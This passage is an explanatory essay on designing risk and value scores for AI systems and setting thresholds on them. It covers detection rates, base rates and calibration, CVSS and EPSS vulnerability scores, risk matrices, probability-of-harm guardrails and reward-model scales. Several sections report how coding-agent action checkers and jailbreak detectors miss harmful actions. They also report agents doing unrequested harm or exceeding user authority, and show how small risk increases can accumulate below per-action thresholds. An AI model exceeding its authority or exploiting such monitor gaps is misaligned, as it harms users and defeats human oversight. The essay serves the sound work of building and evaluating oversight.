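# Designing AI risk and value scores on which people can set meaningful thresholds

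## What scores and thresholds do

A risk score is a number an AI system attaches to a case, such as an action, a text or an answer, to show how likely or how serious a bad outcome is. A value score shows how good an option is. Neither has any effect until somebody chooses a threshold, the score at which the system starts to handle cases differently. If a message or command has a risk score below the threshold, the system sends or runs it. Otherwise, the system blocks it or passes it to a person.

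The work is therefore split between the scorer, which is the model that produces the number, and the overseer, the person or body that sets the threshold and is accountable for it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) defends this division for models that predict disease. It calls it a myth that the threshold is part of the model, because one model can serve several decisions. For example, a risk of cancer high enough to justify a scan may be too low to justify surgery. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme in which the modellers give the clinical team a table of several thresholds, with the expected number of alerts and accuracy at each, and the clinicians pick one.

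Meta splits the work in the same way for software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change is to cause an incident in its live services. Each organisation inside Meta can set its own threshold. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people can go live before a colleague has reviewed them, but for some automated sources with a clean record, the threshold is the safest 50%.

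### Four outcomes

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands, moving files and sending messages, takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A scorer gives each action a risk score before it runs, and the overseer is choosing between a lower threshold, A, and a higher one, B. With either threshold, each action has one of four outcomes. The system either flags a harmful action (a true positive) or lets it run (a false negative, or miss), and either flags a harmless action (a false positive, or false alarm) or lets it run (a true negative).

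| | Threshold A (lower) | Threshold B (higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |
| Harmless actions allowed | 9,405 | about 9,850 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 55% |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the system catches. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags; medical papers usually report its complement, specificity. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, since "a false-alarm rate of 5%" sounds as if 5% of alarms were false. Threshold A has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 85% of its alarms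 are false, because 5% of the 9,900 harmless actions is 495 false alarms and only 100 actions are harmful.

A better scorer can improve both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, whereas moving the threshold only trades one for the other. Lowering the threshold from B to A gives the overseer 30 more catches and about 445 more false alarms, or roughly 15 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Wynants and colleagues show the same trade-off in an ovarian cancer model. At a threshold of 6% predicted risk, the model detects 98% of the cancers, and 64% of the patients it flags have cancer. At 50%, it detects 76% of the cancers, and 85% of the patients it flags have cancer. Because sensitivity changes with the threshold, a report of a model's sensitivity is incomplete without the threshold used.

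The arithmetic also assumes that someone acts on the flags. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives reason to doubt this. A smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest smoke may go off so often that residents learn to ignore it, which can leave them at greater risk than a less sensitive alarm would. Similarly, OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall in a language model it trained to review code because, in its experience, people bypass tools that raise too many false alarms.

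### The base rate

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, 1% in the example. It plays no part in sensitivity or in the false-alarm rate, each of which concerns only one class of case, but it has a large effect on positive predictive value. With π for the base rate:

PPV = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

At threshold A this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%. If the agent improves so that only 10 of its 10,000 daily actions are harmful, the same scorer at the same threshold catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. If 1,000 of the actions were harmful, 67% of the flags would be correct. An overseer who watched only the share of correct flags would wrongly conclude that the scorer had got worse in the first case and better in the second.

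When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate affects the share of correct flags more than anything else in the formula. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-generated images with the same base rate and sensitivity as threshold A but a false-alarm rate of 1%. In that example, 48% of flags are correct.

Evaluations of detectors often don't show how the share of correct flags changes with how common attacks are. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless cases, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then trained their own detectors and calculated how they would perform if 2% of sessions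 were attacks. One detector that separated the classes well would raise 12 false alerts for every true one, so 7.6% of its flags would be right. That figure moved between 3.9% and 11.7% depending only on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. The formula for this share is exact, but the false-alarm rate that goes into it applies only to a particular mix of harmless cases.

Language models that check scientific references for fabricated entries have the same problem. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of entries were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. A benchmark's ranking of such tools still holds at any base rate, so people can use it to choose between tools, but not to estimate reviewers' workload.

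### Why a good ranking does not make a number readable

Discrimination is how well a score ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

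AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scorer's developer halved every score, neither the order nor the AUROC would change. But an overseer who had been blocking actions at 0.5 would now block only those that used to score 1.0, and there may be none. The overseer also needs calibration, the agreement between scores and outcomes. Of the cases with a score of 10%, for example, about 10% should turn out harmful. Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A scorer that gave every one of the agent's actions a score of 1% would be calibrated on average, since 1% of them are harmful, but no threshold on that score could separate the harmful actions from the rest. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging a model on discrimination, calibration and usefulness for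 the decision at hand.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year heart risk that were tested on two million patients. The models ranked people almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but at the usual threshold of 20%, the first selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention and the second selects 206. The second model had the slightly better AUROC but overestimated risk, so the actual rate of heart disease among people it scored at 20% was lower than 20%. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports the same pattern for blood clots in the leg. Of five models with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84, one overestimated risk in part of the range and another underestimated it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) studied guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, and found that some of the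 strongest classifiers gave less reliable confidence estimates than a competing model.

A score can have a high AUROC and still have no usable threshold. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a tool that uses a language model to detect attempts to talk another model out of its safety rules ("jailbreaks") and reports its confidence between 0 and 1. The developer sets the threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. The default model has an AUROC of 0.928 on a test set in which half the examples are attacks, but its recall is zero at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the running example, an overseer who accepted 99 false alarms a day would catch nothing. Coarse scores are a likely cause. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, which leaves few useful places to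 set a threshold. Performance can also vary by kind of attack. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), several families of jailbreak kept a high AUROC even though few of the attacks in them reached the threshold in use.

### Where such scores are in use in late 2026

Content moderation is the most familiar use of scores and thresholds. OpenAI offers developers a free service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harmful content, including harassment, self-harm and violence. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that they may need to reset their thresholds when it upgrades the model. It defines the score as the model's confidence, so higher scores mean more confidence, but the definition doesn't specify how often content with a given score is harmful. *openai moderation guardrail*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, shows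 developers how to be stricter by lowering the threshold to 0.1, but they have to find out for themselves how many more harmless posts that would block.

Language models can also grade cases on a scale written into their instructions. At Meta, a model reviews code changes that have passed the Diff Risk Score check, and a change can skip human review only if the model reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a model grade the harm in recorded sessions of its coding agent from 0 to 10, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic used this threshold only to calculate a statistic, not to block actions. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users had approved actions by hand contained unrequested harm at 7 or above, compared with 2.4%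 of those with automatic approval.

Automatic approval is the use closest to the running example. Since August 2026, an automated checker has decided by default which actions Anthropic's coding agent may take in new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its apps. Anthropic argues that people had stopped reading the approval prompts. In a study, 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters had planted, while the checker blocked 89%.

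Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier, two-stage version of auto mode. The first stage was a fast filter told to err on the side of blocking. It flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, all of which Anthropic counts as false alarms, and missed 6.6% of a separate set of dangerous actions. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. For the agent with 100 harmful actions a day, the filter alone would catch 93 of them and raise about 840 false alarms, while the two stages together would catch 83 and raise about 40. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the 83 could easily be 75 or 90.

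Error rates can be very different in other cases. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on maintenance tasks, many of which left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. The checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, missed 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80%. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Most of the forbidden actions broke rules that the request didn't state, and when the researchers added those rules, the miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%. The samples are small (24 forbidden actions for Claude Code), but an overseer who had planned on a miss rate of 17% would have greatly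 underestimated the misses on tasks like these.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of approval in Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where they needed no approval. A reviewing model checked the other 720 and refused 7. That is a very light burden on users, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

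### Predicting what a threshold will do

Anyone who moves a threshold is making a prediction about harms and false alarms, even if they don't write it down. A score supports a meaningful threshold if the overseer can predict what moving the threshold will do and the prediction comes true. In the running example, the overseer should be able to say beforehand that moving from B to A will flag about 475 more actions a day and that about 30 of them, or 6%, will be harmful. If the score is calibrated, the overseer can get the 6% by averaging the scores of the actions between the two thresholds. After a few weeks at A, the logged results should roughly match this prediction.

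Meta's score does well on the first part, at least for volume. It is a percentile, so an organisation that moves its threshold from the 25th to the 50th knows that twice as many changes will get past that check. It can't predict from the percentile alone how many incidents will follow. Adams and colleagues report that when Meta made this move, changes that went through the automated process caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. But that figure covers every change the process has ever reviewed, and the process selects low-risk changes, so the figure can't show whether the move itself had the expected effect.

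Such predictions have often failed when researchers checked them directly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity guardrail with a threshold that gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new kinds of harmless task, the same threshold flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of the other's. In *Beyond AUROC*, a threshold chosen to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts flagged a larger share of real users' prompts, because the curated prompts had lower scores. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for one classifier of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across several datasets.

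The second part of the test also needs an outcome that somebody can observe, such as a production incident. Whether an agent's action matched what its user wanted may not be observable. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that it never is, because intent has no formal definition and the feedback that users give afterwards measures what they will tolerate. If this is right, people cannot reliably check the predictions of a threshold on a score for "matches the user's intent", however carefully the designers build the scale.

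## Deciding what a risk score measures

Even where people can easily observe outcomes, a threshold means little if the designer never said which outcome the score refers to. A score of 0.3 on an agent's command could be the chance that the command destroys data, the chance that it does so before the end of the day, or how much running it raises that chance. It could also measure something other than a chance. Meta's Diff Risk Score ranks code changes by likelihood, but Anthropic's 0-to-10 grade for coding sessions measures how severe the harm is, and OpenAI's moderation scores measure the model's confidence that a label applies. A score can also report expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by the size of the loss.

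Suppose the agent in the running example proposes three commands, with these invented figures:

| Command | Likelihood of harm | Severity if harmful (0 to 1) | Expected loss | Confidence in the label "touches a live system" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty a shared temporary folder | 0.60 | 0.1 | $30 (60% of $50) | 0.05 |
| Restructure the live customer database | 0.01 | 0.9 | $2,000 (1% of $200,000) | 0.98 |
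| Read a log on a live server | 0.001 | 0.4 | $5 (0.1% of $5,000) | 0.97 |

A threshold of 0.5 on likelihood stops only the first command. The same threshold stops only the second command if it is set on severity, and the second and third if it is set on confidence. Expected loss is in dollars, so it needs a threshold on a different scale. A threshold of $20 stops the first two commands.

Likelihood is enough when all the harms are about equally bad. Severity is enough when the decision doesn't depend on the odds, for example when the overseer wants a backup before any command that could do serious damage. Expected loss is the right quantity for most other decisions, but it requires estimates of both the likelihood and the size of the loss. Confidence is the easiest to misread, because it looks like a probability of harm. When the model in the table is 97% sure that a command touches a live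 system, it could be right 97% of the time, and so perfectly calibrated about the label, even if only one such command in a thousand does any damage. With a vague label such as "toxic", even calibration is poorly defined, because there is no fixed standard for when the label is correct.

### Two scores for the same software flaws

Software security is a well-documented case because two public scores measure different things about the same flaws, and researchers record which flaws attackers later exploit. Each publicly recorded flaw has an identifier called a CVE, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker could use the flaw (including whether the attack works over a network and whether it requires an account) with the damage it could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It doesn't account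 for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, quotes a warning in the CVSS documentation that CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk".

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives the probability that somebody will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates this probability daily from data such as published attack code, the vendor's name and mentions online. EPSS doesn't estimate the impact of an attack or allow for an organisation's defences, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

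The two scores can easily disagree. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example that a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 lying dormant in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. The scores also change differently over time. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) follows one flaw published on 19 December 2025. A week later it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 0.035. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had rated it 8.8, and its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. An overseer with a CVSS threshold of 9 would have dropped the flaw from the list while its estimated chance of attack was rising eighteenfold. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws known to be under attack.

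#### The period and the event

The first version of EPSS predicted attacks over the year after a flaw's publication. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the designers moved to 30 days because security teams decide what to fix in the next round of patches, so a yearly figure didn't match any decision they had to make. When the period changes, thresholds have to be reset. A flaw with a steady 1% chance of attack every 30 days has a chance of about 11.5% over a year, so a rule to patch everything above 10% would include it under the yearly score but not the 30-day one.

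The event that a score predicts needs the same care. EPSS counts any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt fails or the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. Networks of sensors log these attempts, so EPSS can count them. Companies care about successful break-ins, but no comparable record of those exists.

Other definitions of exploitation give very different base rates. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, the company that develops the model, reports attempts against about 12,000 flaws a month, roughly 5% of those with a CVSS score. VulnCheck, a security firm, puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. About 0.1% of the flaws in the 2025 group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied entered CISA's catalogue in the 180 days after the scores were taken. The populations and periods also differ, so these figures are not directly comparable.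 But an overseer who sets a threshold of "2% likely to be exploited" without defining "exploited" could get a long list of flaws or almost none.

Even a small change in the definition of what a score measures can change what a threshold selects. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that when version 4 of EPSS began to count malware activity, the same cut-off started to select a different share of flaws. The scores were now calibrated to a wider event, so the rule's effect changed even though nobody had decided to make it stricter or looser.

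### What thresholds on CVSS and EPSS achieve

Security researchers describe a threshold with three measures. Effort is the share of all published flaws that the threshold selects. Coverage, or sensitivity, is the share of exploited flaws that it selects. Efficiency, or positive predictive value, is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. In the table, the 2022 figures come from Jacobs and colleagues, the 2025 figures from the announcement of version 4, and the 2026 figures from Empirical Security's *Performance*.

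| Threshold | Year | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or above | 2022 | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS v3, set to the same effort | 2022 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS v3, 0.36 or above | 2022 | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| CVSS 7 or above | 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS v4, set to similar coverage | 2025 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| CVSS 7 or above | 2026 | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
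| CVSS 9 or above | 2026 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

The 2026 figures imply that sensors saw attempts against about 3.4% of all flaws. A team that picked flaws at random would have an efficiency of 3.4%. A team that patched everything at CVSS 7 or above would reach only 5.1%, and would have to patch half of all published flaws. Raising the threshold to 9 cuts the number of flaws to patch by more than two thirds and coverage by nearly half, but sensors saw no attempts against more than 90% of the remaining flaws.

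This comparison favours EPSS more than it should, because EPSS's developers produced the figures and the outcome measured is the one EPSS learns to predict. CVSS was never meant to predict that outcome, which is a fair defence of the standard but does little to justify the many patching rules that treat a CVSS threshold as a threshold on likelihood.

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a more independent test. They took each flaw's scores 30 days after its publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and counted how many of those flaws entered CISA's catalogue in the following 180 days. Of the flaws published between March and December 2025, 40 entered the catalogue. The EPSS list included 16 of them and the CVSS list included 5. Many flaws were tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, so their order was arbitrary, but even the most favourable order would have raised the CVSS count only to 9. For the first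 quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included 4 of 11 and the EPSS list 3, though the CVSS count could have ranged from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were ordered. EPSS has a clear advantage in the first group, but the comparison is undecided in the second, which is very small. In both groups, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list.

These tests used version 4. FIRST has published version 5 since June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it ranks exploited flaws better, scoring 0.633 against version 4's 0.514 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.025. These figures measure only ranking, so they can't be used to work out the effort or efficiency at a given threshold.

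#### The surge of 2026

The difference between the two scores matters more now because the number of new flaws has risen sharply. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code. If half of the new flaws score 7 or above, as half of the old ones do, a CVSS threshold of 7 would have selected about 24,000 new flaws in 2025 and about 50,000 so far in 2026.

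Under an EPSS threshold, the workload's growth depends on how many of the new flaws attackers exploit, and the counts differ. VulnCheck finds that the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At an annual rate, that is an increase of about two thirds, while monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740.

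The surge has also changed who supplies the severity scores. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, stopped trying to analyse every CVE. According to The Hacker News (2026), it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CVE's issuer has already given one. Organisations other than NIST had supplied about 76% of the CVSS scores in the first group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied and about 65% in the second. Without those scores, CVSS caught one flaw in the first group and none in the second.

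### Combining likelihood and severity

Multiplying a flaw's CVSS severity score by its EPSS probability does not give an expected loss, because CVSS points are not units of loss and the standard does not define a 10 as twice as damaging as a 5. The product would also mostly reproduce the EPSS ranking, since the CVSS scores of most flaws differ by a factor of two or three, while their EPSS scores differ by a factor of hundreds.

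Many organisations instead rate likelihood and severity on scales such as 1 to 5. They may multiply the two ratings, or put them on the axes of a grid, called a risk matrix, and colour the cells from green to red. In the best-known criticism of this practice, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox treats likelihood times severity as the true size of a risk and shows that a grid can rank risks in the wrong order.

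Even a grid with four cells can give a higher rating to the risk with the lower expected loss. Suppose a risk is rated "high" if its likelihood and severity are both above 0.5, "low" if both are below 0.5, and "medium" otherwise. A risk with a likelihood of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.035. A risk with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is low, but its expected loss is 0.14, four times as large. Among all risks whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every low one has an expected loss of more than 0.125 and every medium one has at most 0.125. An overseer who dealt with the medium ones first would do worse than one who picked among these risks at random. This happens when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare, which is roughly true of the harms AI agents cause.

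Multiplying ratings fails in a slightly different way. Suppose that likelihood and severity are each rated from 1 to 5 and that each step stands for a tenfold increase, with likelihood running from 0.01% to near certainty and severity from $100 to $1 million. An action rated 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity has a product of 6 and an expected loss of $10 (0.1% of $10,000). An action rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has a lower product, 5, but a higher expected loss, $100 (0.01% of $1 million). The ratings are exponents, so the organisation should have added them. The sums are 5 and 6, which put the two actions in the right order.

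Using a grid can be reasonable. People usually draw one up when they have no data for a proper calculation, and it at least makes them state likelihood and severity separately. It ranks risks tolerably well when the severe ones are also the likely ones. An overseer also may not want to rank by expected loss. They may colour the "rare but catastrophic" cell red because they have decided, on reflection, that no number of small savings makes up for a disaster. Cox didn't call for abolishing grids, and gave conditions for colouring them sensibly. Under those conditions, a red cell never shares an edge with a green one, so a slight error in placing a risk can't move it from the worst class to the best.

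The defence is strongest for a committee that considers thirty risks once a year. A scorer that rates thousands of actions a day soon produces enough logs for its designers to estimate likelihoods, so they have little reason to round those estimates into five bands before combining them with other quantities.

### Guardrails with a threshold on the probability of harm

A guardrail can avoid combining two scales by treating harm as a yes-or-no event. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if that probability is too high. Severity then becomes part of the definition of harm. If "harm" covers both a lost file and a lost database, the same threshold applies to both. An overseer who would accept a 5% chance of losing the file but only a 0.01%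 chance of losing the database has to define two events and give each its own threshold.

The risk score in this proposal is deliberately higher than the system's best guess. The system considers many theories of how the world works, weights each by how well it fits the data, and uses each to predict the probability of harm. It then multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted probability and reports the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1% and predict probabilities of harm of 0.1%, 20% and 90%. The weighted average is 2.8%. The products are 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009, so the system reports the second theory's prediction of 20%. A threshold of 5% would therefore block an action that it would have allowed if the score were the weighted average.

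Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true probability is no higher than the cautious figure. They prove this for the simpler of their two settings, where the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The proof requires the true theory to be among those considered, and it doesn't give the amount of data needed. Whoever sets the threshold also has to know that the number is an upper bound. Far fewer than 20% of the actions with a bound of 20% may turn out to be harmful, so the overseer can't use the scores to predict how many flags will be correct.

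#### Harm compared with what?

Some harms can happen whether or not the agent acts. If a live service has a 2% chance of failing today anyway, then even after a harmless command the probability of "the service fails today" is 2%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks everything. The group's 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI", a predictor with no goals of its own that could serve as a guardrail for other systems, still used a threshold on the plain probability of harm. The later version, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares two probabilities: the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, and the probability if it abstains. The difference is in log-odds:

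rise = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Let p₁ be the probability of harm after releasing the answer and p₀ the probability after withholding it. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase, p₁ − p₀, reaches a threshold α. For the failing service, a harmless command gives an increase of zero, however high the background risk is.

Log-odds and plain probabilities can rank two actions in opposite orders:

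| Harm if the system abstains | Harm if it acts | Rise in log-odds | Rise in probability | Extra harms per 10,000 such actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | +2.3 | 0.09 percentage points | 9 |
| 10% | 11% | +0.11 | 1 percentage point | 100 |

With α at 0.5, the guardrail blocks the first action and allows the second. If the threshold is instead a rise in probability of half a percentage point, the guardrail allows the first and blocks the second.

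If every instance of the harm is about equally bad and the overseer wants as few as possible, the rise in probability is the right unit, because the expected number of extra harms is proportional to it. By that standard, the log-odds rule is badly wrong in the table, since it allows an action that causes eleven times as many harms as the one it blocks. Rise in probability suits everyday damage such as lost files and failed deployments, where the overseer can estimate how bad each case is and weigh it against the value of the work.

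Log-odds, the unit that lenders also use for credit scores, suits harms that should hardly ever happen, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. An action that makes a disaster ten times as likely deserves attention even if the new probability is only 0.1%, but a threshold of half a percentage point would miss it. A much smaller probability threshold could catch it, but would also be triggered by trivial estimation errors wherever the background risk was high. A log-odds threshold allows larger increases in probability when the risk is already substantial. With α at 0.5, an action may multiply the odds of harm by just under 1.65, so the guardrail blocks a rise from 0.01% to 0.017% but allows one from 50% to 62%. An overseer worried about both kinds of harm can set a log-odds threshold on the catastrophic event and an expected-loss threshold on the rest.

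The scale also needs a minimum probability, because log-odds are infinite at a probability of 0. Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small fixed value with that value. If a designer set this floor at 0.1%, the first action in the table would show no rise. The floor has to be well below the background probability of the harm the guardrail is meant to catch.

Small rises can also accumulate. With α slightly above 0.1, an agent could take 50 actions that each raised the log-odds by 0.1, and none would be blocked. If the rises added up, the total would be 5, enough to take the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 1.5%. The 2026 proposal therefore has a second threshold, separate from α, for the whole run of the system. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to divide the total allowance among individual actions, and they note that a designer must still establish how the rises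 combine.

Their rule also assumes that abstaining is safe. This is often true for a system that answers questions, but an agent halfway through restructuring a database may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. Even a reckless command can then show no increase in risk when compared with stopping. The designer has to choose a safer default, such as restoring the database to its earlier state, and measure the increase in risk relative to that.

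## Giving a value score a zero point and a unit

A guardrail that compares acting with a safe default still uses probabilities, which run from 0 (the event never happens) to 1 (it always happens). The overseer can also check them by counting outcomes. A value score has no natural minimum or maximum, and nobody can check a score of 3.2 by counting outcomes.

Decision theory measures an outcome's worth as a number called utility, assigned so that a consistent person prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. A person's choices never fully determine these numbers. Suppose an agent can tidy a company's files in two ways, and the overseer's utilities are 0 for leaving the files alone, 6 for compressing them and 10 for removing the duplicates. The overseer is then indifferent between compressing for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of removing the duplicates and a 40%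 chance of changing nothing. If every utility is doubled and reduced by 15, the utilities become −15, −3 and 5, the gamble averages −3, and the overseer still makes all the same choices. But if the agent may only take actions with a utility above 0, it could compress the files under the original numbers and cannot under the new ones.

The same holds for any rescaling of the form a × utility + b with a positive a. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in this way, with different zeros and degrees of different sizes. Rescaling preserves only the proportions between differences, so compressing is 60% of the way from the worst outcome to the best on both utility scales. A threshold on value therefore means nothing until the designer has said which outcome counts as zero and how much value one point represents.

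### Why reward scores have no common zero

Many value scores for language models come from reward models. Developers train these on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, then use the scores to train other models, pick the best of several answers or filter data. The usual formula, set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers, then:

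P(raters prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the rewards until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. The formula uses only the difference r₁ − r₂, so adding the same amount c to both rewards changes neither the probability nor the training loss. Because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, c can be different for every prompt.

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Difference | Raters preferring the better one | Answers above 0 |
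|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 89% | both |
| Prompt 2 | −1.0 | −3.1 | 2.1 | 89% | neither |

The two rows show the same preference, and subtracting 6.1 from the first gives the second. Yet a threshold of 0 passes both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second. These scores are possible whether all four answers are excellent or all four are useless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that anyone who wants to use rewards as a safety gate must first convert them into calibrated probabilities.

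The formula does supply a unit. Each point of lead multiplies the odds that a rater prefers an answer by about 2.7, so 73% of raters prefer an answer that leads by one point. But this unit measures agreement among raters, not the size of the benefit. If 89% of raters prefer one answer because it avoids a spelling mistake, and 89% prefer another because it avoids deleting a customer's data, both answers lead by 2.1 points.

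In practice the offsets aren't arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt and much of what it learns carries over from one prompt to another. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. It pooled the answers to all prompts and kept the 30% with the highest rewards. These had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. So raw rewards carry some information about which prompts received good answers.

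That information was too unstable to support a fixed threshold. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2, a later collection. Differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, although people's ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differed from prompt to prompt. Better answers in HelpSteer2 might also explain part of the increase.

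### A reference option as the zero

The most direct way to set a zero point is to assign zero to an option that is always available and score everything else by how much better or worse it is. For an agent, that option could be doing nothing, and for a model that answers questions, it could be declining to answer. *UtilityBench* (2026), which tests how models perform when some errors are worse than others, uses declining to answer as its zero point.

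Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build the reference into the training data. Their method lets raters reject every answer on offer. If R is the reward of an answer and rejection has a reward of 0, the formula becomes:

P(raters choose answer i) = e^Rᵢ / (1 + the sum of e^Rⱼ over all answers)

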